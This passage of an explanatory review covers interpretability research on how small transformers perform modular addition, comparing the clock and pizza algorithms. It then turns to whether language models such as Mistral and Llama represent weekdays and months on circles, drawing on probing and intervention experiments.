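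The doubled frequency has a larger effect in Yip and colleagues' main network. Attention there can only average, yet the clock formula fits the network's logits better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). They split each ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half. With the absolute-value half alone, the pizza formula fits better (0.99 against 0.85). They trace the discrepancy to a weaker response that most neurons have at twice their main frequency. This response adds the same term as an accompanying pizza, which raises the right answer's score for nearly opposite numbers and lowers it for close ones. The total then depends much less on the difference between the inputs, as in the clock. Yip and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 0.01 and Zhong and colleagues with 2, which may be why the doubled frequency kept its influence in Yip and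 colleagues' network but lost it in Zhong and colleagues'.

### Tests that separate Model A from Model B

Zhong and colleagues trained both models on 80 per cent of the 3,481 sums modulo 59, then looked for differences that the two algorithms would produce.

The first measure is gradient symmetricity. For a given pair of inputs and one possible answer, the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to the first number's embedding lists how fast the logit rises as each coordinate increases. The second number has its own list. If a network only adds the embeddings, a small change to either has the same effect, so the two lists are identical. If it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other, so the lists generally differ. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the two lists over 100 random choices of inputs and answer, where 100 per cent means that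 the lists always have the same direction. It was 99.37 per cent for Model A and 33.36 per cent for Model B.

Model A's result is strong evidence against the clock, but it nearly follows from the design, since constant attention adds the two vectors whatever the network learns. Another algorithm that starts by adding would score just as high.

Distance irrelevance tests the pizza algorithm more directly. On the pizza account, the logit of the right answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are on the circles. Zhong and colleagues took all pairs with the same difference, calculated the standard deviation of their correct logits, averaged this over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is 0 if the difference fully determines the correct logit and close to 1 if it has no influence. Model A had 0.17 and Model B 0.85. A value as low as 0.17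 is hard to explain without something like the pizza factor. A high value is less informative, because it fits any method whose scores ignore the difference. (The contrast is itself in dispute, as Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, report a dependence on the difference in "clock" networks too.)

For the third test, Zhong and colleagues kept only two principal components of the embeddings at a time, so the network received a single circle. They then compared all 205,379 of Model A's logits with the two formulas. For each of the three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

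The two formulas overlap heavily, so even the one that fits worse can explain 75 per cent of the variance. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) built artificial logits from each formula and found that the other explained 81 per cent of their variance. (The pizza factor averages 0.637 and its square averages 0.5, and 0.637²/0.5 is 0.81.) A fit of about 80 per cent therefore favours neither algorithm. They instead measured how much more variance the pizza formula explains once the clock formula is included. The gain is 19 percentage points for artificial pizza logits, but it was never more than about a tenth of a point for the networks in their main comparison.

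Isolating circles also affects accuracy as the pizza algorithm predicts. With one circle, Model A gets 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy drops to zero at particular differences between the inputs. With three circles, it gets 91.4 per cent right. Zhong and colleagues elsewhere report 99.7 per cent for the same three circles, perhaps because there they removed only the accompanying circles from the embedding. With one circle, Model B's accuracy doesn't vary with the difference between the inputs, and with three it gets every sum right.

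Model B matches the clock algorithm less closely than Model A matches the pizza algorithm. With only one circle, Model B's correct logits vary with the sum of the inputs, which the clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the final scoring step becomes unreliable when most of the circles are missing.

### How much attention it takes

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between Models A and B. They introduced an attention rate, from 0 to 1, that blends constant attention with ordinary attention. A rate of 0 gives Model A, and 1 gives Model B. In one set of runs they varied only the rate, and in another they also varied the width of the residual stream from 32 to 512.

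Among networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates mostly produced pizzas and high rates mostly produced clocks, with a fairly sharp change between them. As the network gets wider, the change moves to higher attention rates along an almost straight boundary. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does less for attention, since an attention weight is a single number at any width. They extrapolated from this boundary and trained transformers with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024. After several tries they got a pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 per cent, so attention makes a clock possible but does not guarantee one.

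Zhong and colleagues suggest that networks near the boundary might mix the two algorithms, running a clock on some circles and a pizza on others. In one network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually faded.

How the two numbers enter the network also affects what it learns. Zhong and colleagues found that networks without attention tended towards the pizza algorithm when they added the two embeddings before the first layer, more so with a second hidden layer. When the networks instead received the two embeddings side by side as one longer vector, distance irrelevance was very high and circular embeddings were rarer. Sager and colleagues' networks also receive the two numbers side by side, and their distance irrelevance, above 0.97, fits this pattern.

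### Most of the networks had no clean circle

All the results about attention rates come from networks with circular embeddings, which were a minority. Zhong and colleagues discarded runs that made errors on new sums, then measured the circularity of the rest. They checked how closely each of the four largest principal components of the embeddings matched a wave of a single frequency, and averaged the results. They counted a network as circular if its average reached 99.5 per cent, and Models A and B both had about 99.8.

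| Layers | Share of networks with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

The other networks also add correctly. Some arrange the numbers along something like a line, and some along three-dimensional loops that resemble Lissajous curves, which come from plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. Zhong and colleagues left open how these networks compute their answers.

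The percentages probably understate how common circles are. If two circles have the same size, principal component analysis cannot distinguish them, so each component can mix their two frequencies. Such a network would fail the circularity test even though both circles are intact. For this reason, *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) instead uses a Fourier transform, which it says reveals circles better. The threshold of 99.5 per cent is also strict enough to exclude a network with slightly distorted circles.

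Even so, these figures weaken the toy results as a basis for predictions. Nanda and colleagues found the clock so consistently that circles looked close to inevitable. Zhong and colleagues trained far more varied networks on a task where circles are the natural solution, and found clean circles in about a third of the one-layer networks and roughly a tenth or fewer of the deeper ones. Language models have dozens of layers, and modular addition is at most a tiny part of what they learn. In 2023, these results alone were reason to look for circles in a language model, but not to expect them with much confidence.

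## Are clock and pizza two algorithms or one?

Zhong and colleagues' result mattered beyond modular addition because it seemed to refute the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. If two small transformers can learn different algorithms from the same table of sums, a toy network is a poor guide to a large language model. Overlapping groups of researchers argue in two 2025 papers that the result does not refute the hypothesis. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all carry out one abstract algorithm. In the other paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further, claiming that clock and pizza networks compute with the same shape and that the clock as Zhong and colleagues described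 it does not occur naturally.

### One wave for each number

Both papers model the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron as one wave in the first number plus one wave in the second:

$$\cos(wa-\varphi)+\cos(wb-\psi)$$

The angles φ and ψ are the neuron's phases. The pre-activation is largest when the first number is at angle φ on the circle and the second is at ψ, and the neuron's output weights are largest for the answer at φ + ψ. If the two phases are equal, that answer is at 2φ, which is the pattern Yip and colleagues found with constant attention. Nanda and colleagues fitted their neurons with formulas that contain products of waves, but they were describing the output after the ReLU, which creates products even if its input contains none.

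McCracken and colleagues tested the model by replacing neurons with fitted waves and checking whether accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. They trained ten networks for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Networks without attention passed this test across a wide range of settings when waves replaced the neurons in every layer. In transformers, the model works only for the first layer, since neurons in later layers also respond directly to a + b. The model also fits wide networks better. At 512 neurons, a common width in this research, some neurons also respond to a second frequency, but this effect fades as the layer widens towards 16,384 neurons.

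The same experiments explain two odd results in earlier work. The first is that some networks without attention had learned every available frequency, which McCracken and colleagues attribute to the lack of a trained embedding table. Adding one, or a second layer, cuts the frequencies to a handful, though they don't know why. The second is that Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks contained lines and Lissajous-like loops. In a network with key frequencies 8, 25, 35 and 42, two principal components trace a circle if they have the same frequency and a Lissajous curve if they don't. Many of the networks that failed the circularity test therefore probably do compute with circles.

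### The Chinese Remainder Theorem, exact and approximate

Suppose the modulus is a product of whole numbers that share no factors, such as 12 = 3 × 4. According to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a number from 0 to 11 is then fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. This lets us split one addition into two smaller ones. For 8 + 6 on the twelve-hour clock:

- Divided by 3, the remainders are 2 and 0, so the answer has remainder 2. The candidates are 2, 5, 8 and 11.
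- Divided by 4, the remainders are 0 and 2, so the answer again has remainder 2. The candidates are 2, 6 and 10.

Only 2 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that all have the same remainder. (The example in McCracken and colleagues' main text uses 91 = 7 × 13 but misprints the 13 as a 3. Their appendix has it right.)

Circles can do this exactly. On the twelve-hour clock, a circle with k = 4 has period 3, so a number's place on it depends only on its remainder after division by 3. A circle with k = 3 does the same for division by 4. When we add the clock scores from these two circles, the answer 2 gets the maximum score of 2, and no other answer scores more than 1.

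A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 doesn't split like this, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbouring numbers on one circle. With p = 113 and k = 14, adding 8 to a number moves it one place around the circle, so c − 8, c and c + 8 are neighbours and get nearly the same score. With k = 35, the neighbours of c are c − 42 and c + 42. Each circle narrows the answer down to a run of neighbours, and the correct answer is in all of the runs. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. In terms of scores, it is the familiar scheme in which the right answer scores high on every circle, while the scores of wrong answers vary from circle to circle.

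They also estimate how many circles a network needs. A wrong answer that is off by d is a threat only if kd/p is close to a whole number for every frequency k in use. With randomly chosen frequencies, the chance of this shrinks exponentially as their number, m, grows. The number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to p, so it is enough for m to grow like the logarithm of p. More exactly, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

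$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

Here δ and ρ are numbers between 0 and 1 that we choose. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, the condition becomes m > ln p, and ln p is 4.7 for p = 113. The main network of Nanda and colleagues uses five frequencies. With equal weights, its right answer leads by at least 2.41, well above the 0.78 from the estimate.

McCracken and colleagues state this as a theorem, but in their appendix they call the argument a heuristic. It weights every circle equally, uses an approximation to the cosine that is poor for large angles, and uses the clock's scores without the factor by which the pizza multiplies them. The experiments do support the trend. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, up to moduli in the thousands.

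None of this decides between clock and pizza, since both add up scores from several circles. The link to the Chinese Remainder Theorem is also looser than the name implies. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but their definition doesn't limit how long a run may be, and they acknowledge in the proof that any wave-like neuron satisfies their theorem. A better test is whether networks favor exact cosets when these exist. The team trained 5,000 networks, many of them modulo 66, which has several divisors, and every architecture favored exact cosets. But they had also noticed that networks often learned just one frequency that divided the modulus alongside others that did not, and they found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of neuron. So the networks don't carry out the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem even where they could.

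### When the phases match, the torus flattens into a disc

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' argument bears more directly on Zhong and colleagues' distinction. It concerns all the neurons of one frequency taken together, before the ReLU.

1. Expand the two waves. The pre-activation becomes a weighted sum of four quantities, namely cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), with weights set by the phases.
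2. Suppose every neuron has equal phases, φ = ψ. The cosines then always have the same weight as each other, and so do the sines:

$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\varphi+(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\varphi$$

3. All the neurons together therefore receive only two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the two input points added together, or twice their midpoint. As a and b vary, this point fills a disc, which is the pizza.
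4. Suppose instead that φ and ψ vary independently from neuron to neuron. The neurons together then preserve all four quantities, so the positions of both numbers on the circle can be recovered. A pair of positions on two circles is a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.
5. Adding the two cosines and the two sines turns the torus into the disc, so the disc is a flattened torus.

The clock's circle, with coordinates cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), doesn't appear in either case, because those coordinates contain products and no weighted sum of the four quantities produces a product. If the neuron model holds and the phases of the two numbers follow the same distribution, the circle can't exist before the ReLU.

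The phases in trained networks can fall anywhere between a perfect match and full independence. If a neuron's phases differ by φ − ψ, a fraction sin²((φ−ψ)/2) of its variance lies outside the disc. For a difference of 11 degrees this is about 1 per cent, so such a network technically has a torus, but one flattened almost into a disc.

### Tests on trained networks

The most direct test used the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, their pizza (Model A) and their clock (Model B). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the pre-activations of the neurons of one frequency in each network. In the pizza, two components explained over 99 per cent of the variance and the points formed a disc. The result was the same for the clock and for a network without attention that adds the two embeddings. In a network that receives the embeddings side by side, four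 components explained about 25 per cent each, as expected for a torus.

This result for Model B is striking, and differences in training can't explain it because the network is the same. But it covers only one frequency, so it doesn't show that Model B's other frequencies also form discs. Nanda and colleagues had found that frequencies can differ within one network, with attention multiplying at only two of their network's five.

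For a broader test, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many networks with one hidden layer and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. If the phases match, these pairs lie on the line a = b. Neurons peaked on or near this line in the networks that add the embeddings and in both kinds of transformer, but not in the side-by-side networks. The main text gives a total of 703 networks across the four architectures, but two appendices give 703 for each, which is more likely because 703 isn't divisible by four.

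They measured the difference between the architectures using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions and larger the more they differ. The first two columns of the table use the neurons' peaks and centres of activity, and the last two use Zhong and colleagues' measures.

| Architectures compared | Peak | Centre | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
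| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Ordinary attention and side by side | 0.172 | 0.195 | 1.236 | 1.109 |
| Constant attention and side by side | 0.199 | 0.213 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Added embeddings and side by side | 0.289 | 0.261 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

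These figures come from the appendices. The caption of the main figure gives different values for the first two entries in the top row, 0.0237 and 0.0181, with no explanation, but the two kinds of transformer are the closest pair with either set of values. The differences between them are small but statistically significant. The method also assumes the two-wave model to find the phases, so it can't measure how much multiplication attention adds.

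A last test counted holes with persistent homology, which detects loops and hollows in a cloud of points. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops around a hollow interior. The test covered 100 networks for each architecture at each depth from one to three layers. The first layer was mostly a disc in both kinds of transformer and in the networks with added embeddings, and a torus in the side-by-side networks. From the second layer on, the discs either persisted or became circles, while the tori became circles directly. Fewer discs persisted in transformers with ordinary attention. The method also reported some discs in the logits, but it had missed a small hole in every case checked by hand.

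### Before and after the ReLU

At least for the frequency examined in Model B, a disc before the ReLU contradicts the account that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute to Zhong and colleagues, in which attention has already produced the summed angle. It is compatible with what Nanda and colleagues found, since they read the cosine and sine of the summed angle from the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU. At the three frequencies where attention multiplied little, the neurons should receive something close to a disc anyway.

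The read-off test also bears on the pizza factor. A plain cosine of the summed angle explained at least 93 per cent of the variance in their network's readout, but could explain only 81 per cent in a pure pizza network's, so their network's readout depends less on the difference between the inputs.

This doesn't mean attention did the multiplying. In the main network of Yip and colleagues, attention could only average, and the neurons' weaker response at twice their main frequency still produced clock-like logits. Writing the pizza factor as a sum of waves shows how such a response could have so large an effect:

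$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\approx 0.637+0.424\cos(w(a-b))-0.085\cos(2w(a-b))$$

The doubled frequency contributes a negative multiple of cos(w(a−b)). If the multiple has magnitude 0.424, this contribution cancels the middle term and leaves a nearly constant factor. The clock formula then explains about 99 per cent of the variance. Across the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, about 84 per cent of neurons had their second-strongest frequency at exactly twice the strongest.

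Their result is also a reason for caution about the 99 per cent in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' test, because a component that explains little of the variance before the ReLU can still have a large effect on the output. In Yip and colleagues' main network, a single frequency explained over 96 per cent of the variance in most neurons' pre-activations, but the remainder was enough to make the logits look like a clock's.

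Independent phases offer another route to the clock's scores. The integral that explains the pizza's readout assumes matched phases. With independent phases, the corresponding integral runs over both φ and ψ:

$$\iint \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(wa-\varphi)+\cos(wb-\psi)\big)\cos(wc-\varphi-\psi)\,d\varphi\,d\psi=\tfrac{16}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The pizza factor has disappeared because changing a or b only shifts where the waves start, and the integral covers every starting point. A network with a torus can therefore produce the clock's scores with ordinary ReLU neurons and no attention. This fits the networks of Zhong and colleagues and of Sager and colleagues that receive the numbers side by side, whose scores hardly depend on the difference between a and b.

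The integral account of the readout is incomplete. Yip and colleagues used it to prove an upper limit on the MLP's error from the weights alone, without running the model on every input. The limit was between 48 and 70 per cent of the integral's average size, many times the actual error. They think the limit is so loose because they don't fully understand why the neurons' errors cancel as well as they do.

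### Why the old measures separated the models

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance detect whether a neuron's two phases match, and do not identify two algorithms. On both measures, networks that add the embeddings, where the phases have to match, are at one extreme and side-by-side networks are at the other. Transformers with ordinary attention spread widely between these extremes and overlap with constant-attention transformers, so neither measure always separates the two kinds of transformer.

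They attribute the spread to how far a network moves its neurons' peaks away from the line a = b and how well its frequencies complement each other. If the pizza factors of several circles even out, the total score varies little with the difference between the inputs, and other variation makes up a larger share. This raises distance irrelevance even if every circle is a pizza. Model B's high score is therefore weaker evidence for a clock than it seemed in 2023.

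The difference in gradient symmetricity is harder to dismiss. The distance of 0.775 between the two kinds of transformer is the smallest in its column, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe it in their table as a very strong difference. They therefore overstate the similarity when they conclude that the two are very close under all metrics. We would expect a difference here if ordinary attention does some multiplying, and they report signs that it does. In an appendix, they note that some first-layer neurons in these transformers respond directly to a + b as well as to each number, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinear layer.

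Training may also account for some of the disagreement, because the settings differed considerably.

| | Modulus | Sums used for training | Neurons | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | 113 | 30% | 512 | 1 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 59 | 80% | 512 | 2 |
| Yip and colleagues | 59 | 80% | 512 | 0.01 |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, ordinary attention | 59 | 90% | 1,024 | 0.000025 |
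| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, constant attention | 59 | 90% | 1,024 | 0.000001 |

(One of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' appendices gives 512 neurons.) The last two decay figures aren't on quite the same scale as the others, because the optimiser applies them differently. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained on batches of 59 sums, whereas Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues used the whole training set for every update. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' two kinds of transformer also had different learning rates and decay strengths, so attention wasn't the only thing that varied. These differences don't affect the disc in Model B, but they limit what we can infer from the large samples about networks trained as Nanda and colleagues or Zhong and colleagues trained theirs.

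### One strategy, with differences inside each circle

Much of the dispute is about what counts as an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues mean the strategy of the whole network, while Zhong and colleagues mean what happens on one circle. The case for a single algorithm is strong at the level of the whole network, because all these networks represent the numbers on a few circles, score every answer on each circle, and add the scores. McCracken and colleagues allow that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can implement this strategy. In an appendix, they place their claim at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the level of what a system computes, which he kept separate from how the system computes it. On that reading, Zhong and colleagues could also be right.

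The evidence from a single circle is mixed. Before the ReLU, clock and pizza transformers mostly have the same disc, so the shape there no longer distinguishes them. Their attention layers differ because only ordinary attention can multiply, though how much the multiplication contributes seems to vary between networks and even between frequencies. Model A's scores also depend far more on the difference between the inputs, the property Zhong and colleagues used to define the pizza.

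The clock and the pizza are best seen as two ends of a range of possible scores, and networks can produce these scores in several ways. To tell the two algorithms apart in a language model, researchers would have to measure what the neurons receive and whether the scores weaken when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, since finding the cosine of a summed angle after an MLP would not be enough.

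## Do language models place weekdays and months on circles?

A toy network learns its circles from a table of sums. A language model learns to predict the next piece of ordinary text, which is full of weekdays and months but contains little explicit arithmetic modulo 7 or 12. Engels and colleagues looked for circles in three such models anyway: GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Liu and colleagues' toy circles inspired their test problems, but they chose sums that people do in everyday life. Counting forward from a weekday is addition modulo 7, and counting forward from a month is addition modulo 12. (A weekday here is any of the seven days, including Saturday and Sunday.)

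Adam Yedidia found a similar shape in a language model in 2023, before the work on weekdays and months. The vectors GPT-2 uses to mark positions in a text form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. But GPT-2 stores those vectors as separate parameters, whereas a weekday is something the text is about.

### A search that could have found other shapes

Engels and colleagues wanted to search a model's activations for any feature with more than one dimension, without choosing a candidate such as the weekdays in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector by adding up some of these directions, each multiplied by a positive number. Training penalises it for using many directions at once, so ideally each direction ends up representing one feature.

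That ideal assumes that features are one-dimensional. To rebuild the points on a circle, an autoencoder could learn just two directions, but it would have to use both for nearly every point. The penalty is smaller if it learns many directions spread around the circle and uses only a few of them for each point. Engels and colleagues saw this happen when they trained autoencoders on artificial circles. A circle should therefore appear in the dictionary as a family of related directions, which they searched for in three steps:

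1. Group the dictionary's directions by how similar they are.
2. Rebuild the model's activations using only the directions in one group.
3. Plot the result along its principal components, and score how well it resists being split into one-dimensional features.

Real data never exactly meets the criterion for a single feature, so the scores measure how close it comes. The separability index measures how much information one coordinate of a flat plot gives about the other, after the plot is rotated to make this as small as possible. It is close to zero for something like latitude and longitude. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band across the plot. A high share suggests that the plot combines features that appear one at a time, such as separate directions for different breeds of dog. A circle should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

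Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 directions in layer 7 of the smallest GPT-2 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups by eye. In three groups, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in the right order. When the researchers ranked all 1,000 groups by a combination of the two scores, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining the scores moved months down to 105th. The circles therefore score highly, but so do other groups, and it is unclear whether those groups have meanings that the researchers missed.

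Weekdays and months again formed rings in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues looked at about 2,000 groups there and found nothing else as clear. They didn't train an autoencoder for Llama 3 8B. Instead, they found its circles by applying principal component analysis to its activations on the test problems. The circles appeared in many layers but not all.

### Counting forward from a day or a month

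A typical test prompt was "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and steps of one to seven days give 49 such prompts, and twelve starting months and steps of one to twelve months give another 144. Engels and colleagues took the highest-scoring weekday or month as the model's answer, so guessing would get about one in seven weekday problems and one in twelve month problems right.

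| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 places weekdays and months on circles but does no better than guessing at modular addition with them, so the circles alone are not enough for it. They could help with something else, such as continuing a list of days.

The two larger models, Mistral and Llama, can do many of these sums, but they fail when the same sums are written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡", which is the one task that toy networks do perfectly. So the two models don't seem to have a general procedure for addition modulo 7 that they can apply to digits. Unfamiliar notation may be part of the problem, since the models are small and the prompts gave no examples.

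The mistakes also differ between the two models. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays, 13 are one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months are one month too early. Rotating slightly too little around the circle would produce such mistakes, but so would counting the starting day as day one. All 20 of Llama's wrong weekday answers are Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, however far those days are from the right answer. That looks more like defaulting to a few answers than a small error in an angle.

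### What happens when researchers move the day

To test whether Mistral and Llama use their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the token for the starting day or month and recorded the effect on the answer. For each layer, they reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the days' positions on a circle. They then moved the point to the position of a different day. They set the rest of the activation at that token to its average over all prompts, because it might also encode the day outside the circle.

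In the early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day, and it usually worked better than replacing all five components. The effect was clearest for weekdays. It faded after about layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token, so later changes to the original token have little effect on the answer.

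They also tried the plane that the autoencoder had found in Mistral's layer 8. Intervening on it left the new answer's logit 2.01 above the old answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted directly to the weekday prompts. When they applied both layer 8 planes to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still worked, with a lead of 2.32, but the directly fitted plane had no effect. The autoencoder's plane is therefore less likely to be an accident of these prompts.

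A position on the circle is enough to set the day the models count from, which is good evidence that they use the circle, but it doesn't settle how they do the addition. Engels and colleagues also moved the point representing the day to positions inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, and found that the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. But their map shows only the highest-scoring answer at each position, so it would look like seven slices whether the model's response changed gradually or suddenly.

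The answers also lie on a circle. Principal component analysis by itself showed no clear pattern at the final token in layer 25 of Mistral. Engels and colleagues then subtracted everything that the starting day alone or the number of days alone could predict, and the remainder formed a clear ring, with the answers in order. They suggested that the late MLP layers might run something like the clock or pizza algorithm. Both algorithms produce a ring of answers, but other methods could too. Feucht and colleagues later found a different method in Llama-3.1-8B.

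### Does Monday night lie between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues acknowledged that their weekday plots show seven clusters with nothing between neighbouring days. In Mistral, the word "weekend" does lie between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. But a word that refers to two neighbours could land between them just because it has something in common with both.

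Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases that placed a time "very early" or "very late" on each day of the week, and plotted the activations from layer 30 of its 32 layers. The activations for early phrases lay closer to the previous day, and those for late phrases lay closer to the next. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously, which resembles Olah's example of midnight as a point between two days. But they didn't report how large the shifts were or test whether the model uses them.

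Gupta and colleagues later gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}" for 22 clock hours and all seven days, and measured each activation's angle in the plane of the weekday ring. Earlier hours moved the activation towards the previous day and later hours moved it towards the next, but never by more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring worked like the dial of a seven-day clock, the hours of each day would span the whole distance to the next day, and midnight would be roughly 26 degrees from noon.

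Phrases about weather or mood, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Llama represents the hour clearly at the weekday token, but 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lies outside the plane of the ring. The direction that best captures the hour is at 88 degrees to that plane.

Small shifts could still matter to the model, so Gupta and colleagues also ran an intervention. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the hour that Llama expected from the probabilities of 625 ways to write a time. They then changed the activation at the weekday token by the same distance in three ways, at layers 2 to 28:

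| Direction of the change | Effect on the expected hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, halfway to the next or previous day | less than 0.02 hours |
| Random direction | less than 0.03 hours |
| From "early" to "late", leaving out any movement along the ring | up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later |

The last row shows that the ring's null result in the first row isn't due to a weak test, since the same method can change the hour when it moves the activation in the right direction. But Gupta and colleagues report these tests only for Llama-3.1-8B, and Engels and colleagues saw their shifts in Mistral. Mistral might use its ring differently, although nothing so far suggests that it does.

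To check whether something other than time occupies the gaps between days, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. They used a third of them to find the plane of the ring and plotted the rest in that plane. The gaps did not look empty at first, because the points for one day typically scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart.

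They then made seven versions of every excerpt, one for each weekday, and subtracted the average of the seven from each. This removes any shift shared by all seven days but keeps any turn of one day towards its neighbour. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the points formed seven separate clusters, so most of the scatter had come from texts that moved the whole ring without putting points in its gaps.

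Gupta and colleagues read the activations at the weekday because the ring is sharpest there. At later tokens, its radius shrinks to about a tenth of its size at the weekday. This search can't detect anything that depends on later words, because a language model processes text from left to right and hasn't yet processed "night" when it reaches "Monday" in "Monday night".

### Steps in one experiment, a smooth path in another

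Gupta and colleagues also asked how the rest of the model responds to points in the gaps between weekdays. Earlier work had found that the activations produced by ordinary text often lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on later layers. If only the seven weekdays lie on plateaus, ordinary text probably doesn't produce points halfway between two of them.

They averaged the activations for each weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", then drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. At layer 2, they moved the weekday's activation around this curve in equal steps and measured how much each step changed the activation at the end of the sentence by layer 28. Steps near a weekday changed it little, while steps between weekdays changed it much more. The table shows how many times more sensitive a late layer (28 in Llama and Mistral, 42 in GPT-2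 XL) was to changes between weekdays than at them.

| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The seven zones of low sensitivity also extend inwards and outwards from the ring, like spokes, which gave the paper its title. This is strong evidence that Llama and Mistral respond in steps to movement along the ring, but weaker evidence that activations in the gaps are abnormal for the models. For changes in all directions, the difference in sensitivity between the zones and the gaps is small in Llama and Mistral and practically absent in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues say it is uncertain how reliably low sensitivity identifies normal activations.

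Gupta and colleagues tested whether the steps in Llama come from the output, where the model has seven weekday tokens to choose from and none in between. When they removed those tokens from the output, the pattern became weaker, but all seven peaks remained.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, got what looks like the opposite result in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven correct answers. Moving the activation along this curve shifted probability steadily from one day to the next in calendar order, whereas moving it in a straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours.

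They also drew a curve through the model's average output probabilities for the seven answers. Distances along this curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the activation curve, and 0.89 with straight-line distances through activation space. Moving along the activation curve also kept the outputs closer to the output curve, with a total deviation of 0.34 for weekdays, compared with 0.93 for straight lines.

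The second comparison isn't entirely fair, because Wurgaft and colleagues changed only 64 principal components of each prompt's activation when they followed the curve, but replaced the whole activation when they followed straight lines. This difference may have caused some of the extra deviation for straight lines. The output curve is also only an interpolation between seven averages, so an output close to it between two days isn't necessarily one the model would produce without intervention.

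The two groups changed different things at different points in the calculation.

| | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A question about a day some days later | A sentence that mentions a day |
| What the ring stands for | The answer | The day mentioned |
| Where they changed the activation | The last token, just before the answer | The weekday token |
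| Layer they changed, of 32 | 28 | 2 |
| Response to movement along the ring | Smooth | In steps |

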